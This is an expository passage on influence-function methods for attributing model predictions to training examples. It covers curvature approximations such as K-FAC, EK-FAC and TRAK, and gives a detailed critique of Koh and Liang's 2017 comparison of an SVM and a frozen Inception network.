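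G can still be flat in some directions, so researchers usually add damping as well and invert G + λI. The remainder, R, disappears when the outputs fit the labels almost perfectly. It is also exactly zero for a logistic regression on fixed features, so replacing the Hessian with G changes nothing for the frozen network of 2017. In other networks, this replacement discards information. Hong and colleagues point out that the preference for G comes from research on training methods, where numerical stability matters most, and that this doesn't show R is irrelevant to influence.

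### Two small tables per layer

The sampled recursion must restart for each new query and often takes thousands of steps. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, approximates G in a form that one can invert once and reuse. James Martens and Roger Grosse developed it in 2015 to speed up training. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used a corrected version, EK-FAC, to compute influence in language models with up to about 50 billion parameters.

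K-FAC ignores any curvature that links parameters in different layers, so it treats two layers' effects as separate even if they can change the output in similar ways. It also simplifies the curvature within each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of G has a trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is a product ab, where a is the value of an input and b is the slope of the loss with respect to an output. K-FAC treats the a's and b's as statistically independent, which lets it compute the trillion entries from two matrices with a million entries each. One contains the average products of pairs of inputs, and the other contains the same for the slopes. K-FAC can then get the inverse of the large matrix from the inverses of these two smaller ones.

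To estimate the slopes, K-FAC draws labels from the model's predicted probabilities instead of using the labels in the training data. For the usual classification loss, averaging over these drawn labels gives G.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one weight, and a and b are both 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of (ab)², which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of b² and gets 2 × 2 = 4. If b were instead 2 on the examples where a is 0, and 0 on the others, the true curvature would be 0, but K-FAC would still give 4.

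EK-FAC uses the same directions as K-FAC but measures the curvature along each one in another pass through the training data. This makes the estimate exact for a model with one weight, but with many weights EK-FAC still ignores any interaction between the directions.

The training gradients still take a lot of computation, because each has one entry for every parameter under study. Grosse and colleagues share this work across a batch of queries. They compress the query gradients to fit in memory, then score the whole batch in a single pass over the training text. Each further batch requires another pass.

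### Compressing the gradients

The alternative is to compress the training gradients and store them for later queries. Sindlinger and colleagues scored five million sentences using models with around 100 million parameters. The full gradients would have taken about 2,000 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

Random projection shortens each gradient to k numbers, each a sum of the gradient's entries with randomly chosen plus and minus signs. For example, the two-pixel images (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) have a dot product of 0.4. If both signs are plus, the images become 1.2 and 1.2, with a product of 1.44. If the second sign is minus, they become 0.8 and −0.8, with a product of −0.64. Both products are far from 0.4, but their average is exactly 0.4. Keeping more projections usually brings the average closer to the true dot product.

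GradSim scores a training example by the cosine of the angle between its compressed gradient and the query's, which amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. GradSim is a simplified form of TracIn, which adds up such comparisons over several stages of training.

TrackStar also corrects for directions that are common among the gradients. It multiplies each compressed gradient's entries with one another and averages the products, which gives a k-by-k correlation matrix, or a smaller one for each part of the network. It does this for both the training examples and the queries, mixes the two matrices, and uses the result in place of the Hessian. Including the queries reduces the weight of directions that nearly all of them share. Because TrackStar uses the labels in the training data, its matrix generally differs from the one that K-FAC approximates and follows the Hessian only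 loosely. The original method also rescales the gradients using statistics from the training algorithm, a step that Sindlinger and colleagues left out.

TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the change in the model's output instead of its loss. It approximates the network by a linear model around the trained parameters and describes each example by the gradient of the output, which it then compresses to a list φ of k numbers. What remains is a regression with k parameters, small enough for the direct route. For k = 1,000 and 55,000 examples, this takes about 56 billion operations, in addition to computing and compressing the gradients. The full formula includes the leverage correction 1/(1 − h). In practice TRAK uses a shorter one:

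e φ_q · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_z,

where e is the slope of the loss on z with respect to the output, and Φ is the table of all the compressed training gradients. Park and colleagues found that leaving out the leverage correction and the second derivatives of the loss made little difference to the results. TRAK then averages over several trained models and pushes small scores to zero.

The methods differ mainly in how much of the curvature they keep.

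| Method | What it stores to describe curvature | What it discards | Passes over the training data to fit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | two tables per layer | links between layers; dependence between inputs and slopes | 1 |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's directions and a measured curvature for each | links between layers; interactions between directions | 2 |
| TrackStar | correlation matrices of compressed gradients | everything outside the projection; the distinction between actual and predicted labels | 1 |
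| TRAK | a k × k matrix of compressed output gradients | everything outside the projection; the network's own curvature | 1 for each trained model |
| GradSim | nothing | all curvature | 0 |

All five methods still need a gradient for every training example they score. K-FAC and EK-FAC can also work with compressed gradients, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with K-FAC.

### What TRAK preserves

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examines how much error each of TRAK's steps introduces. Its main theorems assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks. The paper compares the extreme case of a query identical to a training example, where that example's influence should be large, with that of a query independent of the whole training set, where every influence should be small.

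Let B be the length of the vector of true parameters, which is large in this setting. Ignoring logarithmic and similarly small factors, the true influence is of order B²/n when the query is identical to the training example and at most of order B/n when it is independent. In both cases, approximating the network by a linear model can introduce an error as large as the influence, so the size of a TRAK score is unreliable, but the gap between the two cases remains. The leverage formula adds a further error that is smaller than the influence by a factor of about √n.

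Projection can close the gap between large and small influences. If the model has d parameters and TRAK keeps k numbers per gradient, the large influences shrink to about k/d of their original size, and the small ones only to about √(k/d). An example's influence on itself is a sum of positive contributions, so removing nine tenths of them removes about nine tenths of the total. For an unrelated query, the contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so removing the same share typically leaves about a third of the total. According to Tong and colleagues, k has to be much larger than d/B² for the strongly influential examples to stand out.

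The simulation used a classifier with 200 parameters and three classes. The table shows the ratio of the 5th percentile of influence in the identical case to the 95th percentile in the independent case. A ratio below 1 means the two groups overlap.

| Influence measured | Ratio |
|---|---|
| true influence | 1.66 |
| linear model and leverage formula, no projection | 1.49 |
| TRAK, k = 75% of d | 1.42 |
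| TRAK, k = 50% of d | 1.11 |
| TRAK, k = 25% of d | 0.89 |
| TRAK, k = 10% of d | 0.42 |

TRAK can therefore separate strongly influential examples from irrelevant ones if k is large enough, but the order of its scores can differ considerably from the true one. Tong and colleagues found qualitatively similar behaviour on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They give only a preliminary analysis of networks with more parameters than examples.

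### Whether better curvature gives better attribution

Hong and colleagues found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. This was not guaranteed, because the influence formula rests on other assumptions that neural networks violate. The researchers introduced the approximations one at a time, first using the Gauss-Newton matrix, then treating layers separately, then applying K-FAC, and varied the networks' depth, width and training time. Most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC's errors in the amount of curvature along each of its directions, which EK-FAC corrects.

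In a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the same correction made almost no difference. Sindlinger and colleagues measured the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the grammatical construction a query tested. With the same compression, the share averaged 56.1 per cent for EK-FAC and 55.9 per cent for K-FAC at a damping of 0.1, and 55.4 and 55.0 per cent at 0.01. Changing the damping had a larger effect than correcting the curvature. They concluded that EK-FAC's extra pass over the data wasn't worthwhile.

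Larger differences in how the methods handled curvature did matter. GradSim was consistently the weakest of the three main methods, while K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. This is compatible with the result on handwritten digits, because finding sentences with a given construction is a different task from predicting how the loss will change, and compression may hide small improvements in the curvature estimate.

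In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data, and measured how well EK-FAC and TrackStar predicted the order of the results for 50 queries. The average rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. Curvature alone doesn't explain the difference, because they compressed the gradients for TrackStar but not for EK-FAC.

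Two methods that follow the course of training did better. SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and approximates the Hessian in each, had a correlation of 0.39. MAGIC reached 0.98 by differentiating through every training step, without estimating the final Hessian. Some of EK-FAC's shortfall may come from its approximation of the curvature, but SOURCE's gain suggests that another part comes from using only the final parameters, which a better Hessian at that point can't correct. MAGIC is much harder to apply, because it requires control of the training run and has to work backwards through all of it for each query.

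## The 2017 comparison: what was done and found

The Hessians of the two models in the 2017 comparison have only a few million entries each, so the approximations developed for large networks are unnecessary. Koh and Liang covered the comparison in a few paragraphs and one figure of a ten-page paper, as the first of four uses for influence functions.

### Two models and one fish

Koh and Liang took photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. They used 900 photographs of each animal for training and 600 other photographs for testing.

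One model was an RBF SVM applied to the raw pixels. The other was an Inception v3 network with every layer frozen except the last, which was trained on these photographs. The weights of the frozen layers came from Keras, a software library that distributes pretrained networks. Training only the last layer is a logistic regression, so the loss is smooth, and a penalty on large parameters gives it a single minimum. The Inception model classified 591 of the 600 test photographs correctly.

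Koh and Liang then picked one test photograph of a fish that both models had classified correctly. For each model, they computed how much each training photograph influenced the loss on the fish, and plotted this against the squared pixel distance between the two photographs. They also showed the two most helpful training photographs for each model, and one of a dog that had helped the network. Their scores are the predicted change in loss from removing a photograph, multiplied by the number of training photographs. A score of +1.8 would mean that removing the photograph is predicted to raise the loss on the fish by about 0.001.

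The influence formula needs a list of parameters, and the choice isn't obvious for an RBF SVM. One option is to use the weights on the similarities, one for each of the 1,800 training photographs. An equivalent approach replaces each photograph with a list of at most 1,800 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of any two lists equals the similarity of the two photographs. For example, two photographs with a similarity of 0.37 could become (1, 0) and (0.37, 0.93). When the photographs are represented by these lists, the curved boundary between dogs and fish becomes flat, and the SVM becomes an ordinary linear one. Its Hessian has about 3.2 million entries, compared with 4.2 million for the last layer of the frozen network.

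Koh and Liang don't say how they represented the RBF SVM for this calculation. In *Extending Kernel Trick to Influence Functions*, Sun and Valaee (2026) derive a general version of influence whose compute requirements depend on the number of training examples instead of the number of parameters. They present it as an efficient alternative for models that are large relative to their dataset, but it works only for models that can be treated as linear.

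### A loss with a corner

The other difficulty with the SVM is that its hinge loss has a corner at a score of s = 1. The slope is −1 below the corner and 0 above it, and the second derivative is zero on both sides and undefined at the corner.

Two training examples with scores of 0.99 and −3 both have a loss with a slope of −1 and a second derivative of zero, so the influence formula cannot distinguish their losses. But the first example stops affecting the boundary once its score has risen by 0.01, and the second only once its score has risen by 4. The formula extends both losses along a straight line, as if neither had a corner. Only the penalty on large parameters then limits the predicted movement of the boundary, and Koh and Liang found that the resulting estimates were considerably too large.

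The ten photographs of fish and dogs show how large the error can be. Suppose the toy classifier uses the hinge loss, with a score of θ for the eight photographs that fit the pattern and −θ for the orange dog and the grey fish. Suppose training also adds a penalty of 0.005θ². Below θ = 1, raising θ lowers eight losses and raises two. Above θ = 1, the eight losses are already zero and the other two keep rising. The best value is therefore θ = 1, which puts eight photographs exactly at the corner of the hinge loss.

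Removing the orange dog leaves the minimum at θ = 1. Below that point, eight losses still fall as θ increases and only one now rises. Above it, the grey fish's loss still rises. The formula instead predicts that θ would move from 1 to 11. The orange dog's gradient is +1, and the only curvature is 0.01, from the penalty, so the predicted change in θ is (1/10) × 1 / 0.01 = 10.

Koh and Liang corrected this by replacing the hinge loss with a smooth approximation when they computed influence:

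t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)).

Here t is a small positive number that sets how sharply the curve bends. When s is well below 1, the exponential is very large and the expression is close to 1 − s. When s is well above 1, the exponential and the expression are both close to zero. The gap between the two losses is largest at the corner, s = 1, where it is t log 2, or about 0.0007 for t = 0.001. With t = 1, the expression is the loss of a logistic regression with its scores shifted by one.

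The smooth version has a second derivative everywhere. At the corner, s = 1, this derivative is 1/(4t), which is 250 for t = 0.001, and it is almost zero once s is more than about 10t away. Training examples on the edge of the margin therefore contribute a great deal of curvature. This reflects how they hold the boundary in place, since moving it one way raises their losses and moving it the other way doesn't lower them, because they are already zero. The table shows the effect on the toy classifier, with every prediction computed at θ = 1.

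| Loss used to compute influence | Curvature | Predicted change in θ without the orange dog |
|---|---|---|
| hinge, second derivative set to zero | 0.01 | 10 |
| smooth, t = 1 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| smooth, t = 0.1 | 2.01 | 0.05 |
| smooth, t = 0.001 | 200.01 | 0.0005 |

The true change is zero, so the prediction improves as t shrinks. With t = 1, the bend is so wide that the loss no longer resembles a hinge.

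### The test on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang tested the correction on a linear SVM that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. They chose a misclassified test image at random and found the 100 training images with the most influence on it. They then retrained the SVM without each of these images in turn and compared the actual change in the test image's hinge loss with the predicted change.

The researchers used the smooth loss only to calculate influence. They kept the weights of the SVM already trained with the ordinary hinge loss, and they also measured the actual changes in hinge loss. With t = 0.001, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a rising straight line. With t = 0.1, it was still 0.91, but it declined when t became too large. Other test images showed a similar trend.

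Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so estimates that were all ten times too large could also have a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. This matters here because the original problem was the size of the estimates. But Koh and Liang also report that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones at t = 0.001.

Koh and Liang suggest that the same approach could work for other models that use functions with corners. Many neural networks contain units that output max(0, x), which has the same kind of corner as the hinge loss. One could train such a network as usual and smooth these units only when computing influence.

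For the photographs of dogs and fish, Koh and Liang used the smooth loss with t = 0.001, but they report no retraining test for the RBF SVM. The result for digits makes it plausible that the smooth loss also works for the RBF SVM, but doesn't establish how accurate it is. The linear SVM used for digits had 784 weights, one per pixel, and many thousands of training images. An RBF SVM can have as many parameters as training examples, so a single photograph may account for a much larger share of the curvature, which makes the formula less reliable.

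### Near neighbours and helpful dogs

In the RBF SVM, influence fell as pixel distance increased, and training photographs far from the test fish had almost none. Among the nearby photographs, fish were mostly helpful and dogs were mostly harmful. Koh and Liang had expected this dependence on distance. They compare the SVM to a soft nearest-neighbour classifier, in which each training photograph counts towards its own label, and counts less the further it is from the test photograph.

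Pixel distance can be small between photographs of very different things. If a row of four pixels has the striped pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), shifting the stripes by one pixel gives (0, 1, 0, 1), and the squared distance between the two rows is 4. A plain grey row, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has no stripes, but its squared distance from the original is only 1. Koh and Liang describe the SVM's match between the test fish and its most helpful training photographs as superficial.

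In the frozen network, influence was much less related to pixel distance than in the SVM. The test fish was a clownfish, and Koh and Liang take the network's two most helpful photographs as a sign that it had detected the distinctive characteristics of clownfish. A photograph's label was also a poorer guide to whether it was helpful or harmful. Both fish and dogs could be either, and some of the most helpful photographs were of dogs that looked very different from the test fish "to the model", meaning in the features that the last layer receives.

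A dog can help the network recognise a fish because both animals provide evidence about the same boundary, just as the brown dogs did for the toy classifier. Their different labels contribute a factor of −1 to the influence formula for logistic regression, so the dog helps only if the product x_q · H⁻¹x of their feature lists is negative.

The features that Inception passes to its last layer are averages of quantities that are never negative, so the plain dot product of two photographs' features cannot be negative. The unexpected sign comes from H⁻¹, which makes some images of the other class helpful. H⁻¹ had a similar effect on the handwritten digits, where it made some 7s harmful to a query that was also a 7.

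Koh and Liang conclude that the two models made the same correct prediction in very different ways. Their scores support this for the chosen fish. The models differed in more than which photographs ranked highest. In the SVM, but not in the network, the label of a photograph close to the query largely determined whether that photograph helped or harmed the prediction.

### Figures that the paper omits

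Koh and Liang describe influence in the network as "much less correlated" with pixel distance than in the SVM, but they give no correlation for either model. The value would depend on whether it was computed from the signed scores or their absolute values. Suppose a fish and a dog at distance 1 from the query have scores of +4 and −4, and another fish and dog at distance 3 have scores of +0.1 and −0.1. The correlation between score and distance is zero, because the helpful fish and the harmful dogs cancel out. If the signs are ignored, the correlation is −1. The SVM finding is about the size of the influence, so a correlation computed from the signed scores could fail to show it.

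They also omit the width of the SVM's similarity function, which is set by the number g in exp(−g·d²), where d is the distance between two photographs. The width determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. If two training photographs are at squared distances of 1 and 2 from the query, the nearer one has 1.1 times the similarity of the other when g is 0.1, and 22,000 times when g is 10. An SVM with g set to 0.1 would draw on much more of the training set than one with g set to 10, so the missing number matters for judging how far the result depends on this particular SVM.

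The comparison uses a single test photograph, of a fish that both models classified correctly. Koh and Liang don't explain why they chose that one. They say that their results comparing influence with retraining on the digits held for other test images, but they don't say this about the fish. Their experiment with altered training photographs covered 591 test photographs, but it left out the SVM and measured only how often the network's prediction flipped, so it can't show whether clownfish or dogs would be as prominent for other test photographs.

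The comparison also omits the SVM's test accuracy and the strength of the penalty in both models. The network's penalty matters because, on these same features, the plain influence formula is accurate only when the penalty is strong.

The sizes of the influence scores are also difficult to compare between the two models because every score is proportional to the slope of the loss on the query. For the smooth hinge loss, this slope falls very quickly once the SVM's own score for the query passes 1. At 1.05, with t = 0.001, the slope is about e^(−50), or 2 × 10^(−22). All the training photographs would then have practically no influence on the loss, though their ranking would stay the same. The logistic loss falls much more gradually, so the network's influence scores need not shrink in this way when it classifies the same fish correctly. Koh and Liang don't give the SVM's score for the fish.

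The experiment was narrower than later accounts can suggest. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 22* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, uses it to introduce "debugging models with influence functions" and lists the training dataset as ImageNet. The SVM and the last layer of the network both learned from only 1,800 ImageNet photographs. There was no known fault to debug, because both models classified the chosen fish correctly. Koh and Liang published their code and data, so others can repeat the comparison with different test photographs and a different kernel width.

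## Why the support vector machine relied on near neighbours, and what the comparison leaves open

In the RBF SVM, a training photograph's influence decreased with its pixel distance from the test fish, and its label mostly determined whether it helped or harmed the classification. Both findings follow from the influence formula. Applying the same reasoning to the frozen network shows how much of its contrast with the SVM comes from its learned features and how much would appear in any linear classifier.

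### From the similarity function to the influence score

Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that represents photograph x in the linear version of the SVM. The dot product of two such lists is the RBF similarity, exp(−g·d²). The SVM's score for x is w·φ(x), where w contains the trained weights (the added constant makes no difference here). Let y be +1 for a fish and −1 for a dog, and let a be the steepness of the smooth hinge loss on the photograph. The value of a is about 1 for photographs inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, about 0 for photographs beyond the margin, and in between at the margin's edge. The gradient of the loss is −a y φ(x).

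A penalty of λ|w|²/2 on large weights adds a curvature of λ in every direction. If the losses on the training photographs add little to this, the Hessian is close to λ times the identity matrix, and multiplying by H⁻¹ just divides by λ. The predicted change in the loss on the query when a training photograph is removed becomes

(1/(nλ)) × (y_q y) × a_q a × exp(−g·d²).

The product of the labels gives the sign, so every fish is helpful to the test fish and every dog is harmful. The exponential makes the influence fall with distance. The factor a is zero for photographs beyond the margin, so they have no influence, however near they are to the test fish. The SVM's score for the test fish is a sum of terms y a exp(−g·d²)/(nλ), one for each training photograph, so a photograph's influence is proportional to its term in that sum.

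The table gives the scores for four training photographs as multiples of a_q/(nλ). The first three have a = 1, and the last lies beyond the margin.

| Training photograph | g = 1 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish at distance 1 | +0.37 | +0.78 | +0.95 |
| dog at distance 2 | −0.018 | −0.37 | −0.82 |
| fish at distance 3 | +0.0001 | +0.11 | +0.64 |
| fish at distance 0.5, beyond the margin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

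With g = 1, the fish at distance 3 has almost no influence. With g = 0.05, it has two thirds as much as the fish at distance 1, and the SVM no longer resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier. (In practice, changing g also changes the trained weights, and with them the values of a.)

When g·d² is small for all pairs of photographs, the similarity is close to 1 − g·d². The squared distance depends only on the lengths of the two pixel lists and their dot product, so the SVM becomes nearly linear. A very large number of input dimensions can have a similar effect. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) proves, under its high-dimensional assumptions, that a regression based on such a similarity function is equivalent to a suitably scaled linear model throughout training by gradient descent. The 2017 SVM was evidently not close to linear in this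 way, because distant photographs had almost no influence on its prediction for the test fish.

### Why the rule holds mostly, not always

Photographs at the edge of the margin add a lot of curvature, so H is not exactly a multiple of the identity. Suppose just one photograph m lies on the edge, and its loss has a second derivative of c. Writing k for the RBF similarity, the inverse Hessian replaces k(q, z) in the formula with

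k(q, z) − k(q, m) k(m, z) / (1 + nλ/c).

The loss on m resists any change in the SVM's score for m, so removing z can freely change the query's score only in ways that keep the score for m the same. The subtracted term accounts for this. When the loss curves sharply, c is large and the denominator is close to 1.

Let g = 1, with z at distance 1 from the query and m halfway between them. The similarity of z to the query is 0.37. The similarity of m to each of them is 0.78, and the product of these two similarities is 0.61. The corrected value is 0.37 − 0.61 = −0.24, so z is now harmful if it is a fish and helpful if it is a dog.

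With a denominator of 1, the sign reverses whenever the squared distances from m to the query and from m to z add up to less than the squared distance from the query to z. For this to happen, m must lie roughly between the other two. If all three are equally far apart, the sign does not reverse. Photographs have so many pixels that a third photograph will rarely lie between two others in this sense, which may be why Koh and Liang found nearby fish "mostly" helpful and nearby dogs "mostly" harmful.

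The correction also shrinks the score of m itself. Setting z = m multiplies m's similarity to the query by (nλ/c)/(1 + nλ/c), which is one eleventh when nλ/c is 0.1. Slightly reducing the weight of m hardly moves the boundary, because the remaining loss on m still holds the boundary in place. Deleting m removes that loss entirely, and the leverage correction for full deletions restores the whole similarity. The 2017 scores don't include the leverage correction, so they may understate how much the SVM depended on photographs at the edge of its margin.

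### Similarity in the network's last layer

For the frozen network, x is the list of features that Inception passes to its last layer. The probability r given to the wrong label replaces a, and the dot product x_q · x replaces the RBF. This dot product is never negative, so if H were a multiple of the identity, every dog would harm the classification of the fish, as in the SVM. Some dogs help because H⁻¹ reverses the sign of their influence. The same reversal occurred in a linear model trained on the raw pixels of handwritten digits, so a dog that helps the network recognise a fish is not evidence that the network is deep.

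The reversal is probably more common in the network than in the SVM. With a narrow RBF, the lists φ(x) of two distant photographs are almost perpendicular, so the curvature from one hardly affects the other. The lists of Inception features all share a large part, roughly the features of an average photograph. H⁻¹ shrinks this shared part, as it did in the two-pixel example, and what remains depends mostly on how each photograph differs from the average. If a dog is high in the features where the clownfish is low, and vice versa, the product of what remains of their lists is negative. Their labels also have opposite signs, so the dog is helpful. This fits Koh and Liang's remark that, to the model, the helpful dogs looked very different from the test fish.

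Pixel distance is a one-sided measure for comparing the two models, because the SVM's similarity is a function of it, while the network's last layer has no access to it. Koh and Liang's experiment with altered training photographs shows that distances in pixel space and in the network's feature space can differ greatly. In pixel space, the alterations moved a photograph by less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training photograph and the centre of its class. In feature space, they moved it by about the corresponding average distance. A weak relation between the network's influence scores and pixel distance was therefore to be expected, and it does not show whether the network relied on near neighbours in its own feature space.

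### Controls that would separate the causes

The SVM and the network differ in their inputs (raw pixels versus learned features), in how they use those inputs (an RBF kernel comparing photographs versus a linear function), and in their loss (hinge versus logistic). Four further experiments would help separate the effects of these differences.

| Control | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| RBF SVM on the Inception features | Does locality come from the RBF or from the pixels? |
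| logistic regression on the pixels of the same photographs | Do dogs help without learned features? |
| the network's influence plotted against feature distance | Does the network rely on near neighbours in its own features? |
| a network trained end to end on the photographs | Does freezing the layers change which photographs matter? |

The derivation suggests an answer to the first question. The SVM formula depends on the photographs only through d, so an RBF SVM on Inception features should show the same decay and much the same dependence on labels, with d measured between features. Its helpful photographs could still resemble the clownfish far more than the pixel SVM's did. The choice of loss matters less for locality, but it affects how many photographs have any influence. With the hinge loss, photographs beyond the margin have practically none, whereas r is never exactly zero.

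No later study seems to have run this whole set of controls, though some come close to one of them. The experiment with the digits 1 and 7 used logistic regression on pixels, but for a different task. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, compared influence with Euclidean distance for a CIFAR-10 test image, using a pretrained VGG-16 network. Influence separated the training images by class, with dogs helpful and horses harmful, while distance was a poor guide to class. In this example, unlike in the 2017 network, a training image's label largely predicted the sign of its influence.

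Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. For each query, they checked whether the training example that a method ranked highest belonged to the class the model had predicted. On average, it did in 62 per cent of cases for pixel distance, 88 per cent for distance between last-layer features, and only 37 per cent for influence. The example ranked highest by influence therefore often wasn't the kind that a nearest-neighbour search in feature space would return.

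Comparing four of the tested methods (influence, relative influence, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos) separates the effect of H⁻¹ from that of the gradients' lengths. Grad-Dot is the dot product of the two loss gradients, and Grad-Cos is the cosine of the angle between them. Relative influence is the same cosine after both gradients are multiplied by H^(−1/2).

| Share of top examples in the predicted class | Gradients at their own length | Gradients scaled to equal length |
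|---|---|---|
| without H⁻¹ | 0.70 (Grad-Dot) | 0.996 (Grad-Cos) |
| with H⁻¹ | 0.37 (influence) | 0.78 (relative influence) |

Including H⁻¹ lowers the share in both columns, as expected if it makes examples of other classes helpful. The lengths have a similarly large effect because they give more weight to examples with a high loss, whatever their class. The spread around these averages was wide, at about 0.3, for every method in the table except Grad-Cos, where it was 0.01.

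Hanawa and colleagues say a method fails if its top-ranked training example is from the wrong class, because users would find it absurd to be told that an image is a cat because a similar image was a dog. They recommend Grad-Cos, but in a two-class logistic regression on non-negative features, Grad-Cos can be positive only for examples with the query's label, so it is guaranteed to pass this test. A training image of a dog is still helpful if removing it would raise the loss on the fish image, even if it makes a poor illustration.

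The control with a network trained end to end is harder to interpret because influence estimates are less reliable for such networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the estimates agreed well with retraining for logistic regression but poorly for networks in which all layers were trained. A different ranking of the photographs could therefore reflect a change in what the network relied on or an error in the estimates.

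### The images that have no score

The network's last layer learned from the same 1,800 photographs as the SVM, but its features came from Inception's earlier training on more than a million labelled ImageNet images. The influence formula for the last layer treats these features as fixed, so it gives no influence scores for the ImageNet images.

This omission matters for Koh and Liang's claim that the network had picked up the distinctive characteristics of clownfish. ImageNet's standard categories include many breeds of dog and anemone fish, the group to which clownfish belong. Inception had therefore already learned features that distinguish these fish from other things, and training on the 1,800 photographs only determined how to weight those features. If we removed the two most helpful photographs and retrained the last layer, all of the features would remain. Because the dog and fish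 photographs also came from ImageNet, Inception's earlier training may have included some of them, possibly even the test image.

The SVM's scores therefore cover all the data behind its prediction, while the network's scores show only which photographs mattered given Inception's existing features. To include the images Inception was originally trained on, one would need that training set and would have to compute gradients for the frozen layers as well.

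### Representer points

Several researchers have argued that neural networks, like the support vector machine, predict by similarity to their training examples, only in a different space. Yeh and colleagues make the version of this argument that applies most directly to the frozen network. If they are right, the 2017 comparison is not simply between a model that matches photographs and one that recognises what a clownfish looks like, though it seems to be.

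Their theorem requires a penalty on the weights of the last layer and a point in training where the gradient is zero. For two classes, with the penalty written as λ|w|²/2, the zero gradient means that

λw = (1/n) Σ y_i r_i x_i,

where the sum runs over the training examples and x_i is the list of last-layer features of example i. Dividing by λ and taking the dot product with the query's features gives the network's score before its conversion into a probability:

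w · x_q = (1/(nλ)) Σ y_i r_i (x_i · x_q).

Each term is a training example's representer value for the query. The SVM's score has the same form, with a in place of r and the RBF in place of the dot product. The theorem covers any network whose last step before the output is linear, however many layers come before it. If a network was trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues use the penalty to train a new last layer that imitates the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the new layer's outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original network's.

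In one application, they trained a network to recognise animals and examined its errors on antelopes. It misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photographs were among those that lowered the score for "antelope" the most. These four showed antelopes next to other animals, such as zebras or elephants, and were labelled as the other animal. This labelling is a plausible cause of the errors, and a person can check it by looking at the photographs.

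Representer values and influence can differ on whether an example supports a prediction. If we replace H with λI in the influence formula, a training example's influence equals its representer value multiplied by y_q r_q. The two methods therefore differ in an example's sign or ranking only because influence accounts for the other examples' curvature. Inception's features are non-negative, so every dog has a negative representer value for the test fish and lowers its score, even a dog that is helpful by its influence. These results are compatible because the representer value is the dog's term in the finished sum, while influence estimates how the whole sum would change without the dog, including changes in the other terms.

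Representer values describe the score, not the loss, so they remain usable when the model is very confident. By contrast, for more than 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images that Yeh and colleagues examined, the loss was so flat that the computed influence of every training image was zero. However, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, points out that representer values depend only on the last layer's representation. Like the 2017 influence scores, they leave out the images that formed the features.

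### Similarity measured by gradients

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, define a similarity that takes in all the layers. Two inputs are similar if changing the network's output for one of them also changes its output for the other. Let f(x) be the output and ∇f(x) its gradient with respect to the parameters. The smallest change in the parameters that raises f(x) by a small amount ε is ε ∇f(x)/|∇f(x)|². It changes the output for another input x′ by

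ε ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / |∇f(x)|².

Dividing by both lengths instead gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is between −1 and 1. For a linear model, ∇f(x) is x, so the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the inputs.

Charpiat and colleagues deliberately leave out both the loss and the Hessian. If some labels are wrong, the loss gradients at the end of training partly reflect this noise, whereas the output gradients at the trained parameters don't use the labels. Their motivation was a network that aligned satellite images with maps of buildings. The training maps were misaligned by a median of 18 pixels, but three rounds of training and realignment reduced this to 3.5 pixels. The researchers attribute the improvement to averaging. If the same image appears several times with different random errors in its label, the network can do no better than predict the average,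 in which the errors partly cancel. Different images with similar output gradients should show a weaker version of the same effect. On this account, the network's prediction is partly an average over neighbours in gradient space.

### Domingos's kernel-machine claim

A kernel, such as the RBF, is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the dot product of some list of features for each. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that this description also fits deep networks.

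The proof follows the output for a query during training. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the total loss. If the steps are so small that training is practically continuous, the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −Σ L′_i ∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i),

where L′_i is the slope of the loss on training example i with respect to the output for that example. At each moment, an example therefore changes the output for the query in proportion to its own remaining error and its gradient similarity to the query. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

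f(x) = b(x) + Σ a_i K(x, x_i).

Here b(x) is the output before training, and K is the path kernel, the gradient similarity added up over training. The coefficient a_i is the average of −L′_i, weighted by the similarity at each moment.

Domingos concludes that the weights of a network are a superposition of its training examples. He also doubts the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data, because he argues that it only selects from the gradients of a function fixed in advance. He thinks this also explains why networks often fail on inputs far from their training data, as kernel methods are known to do.

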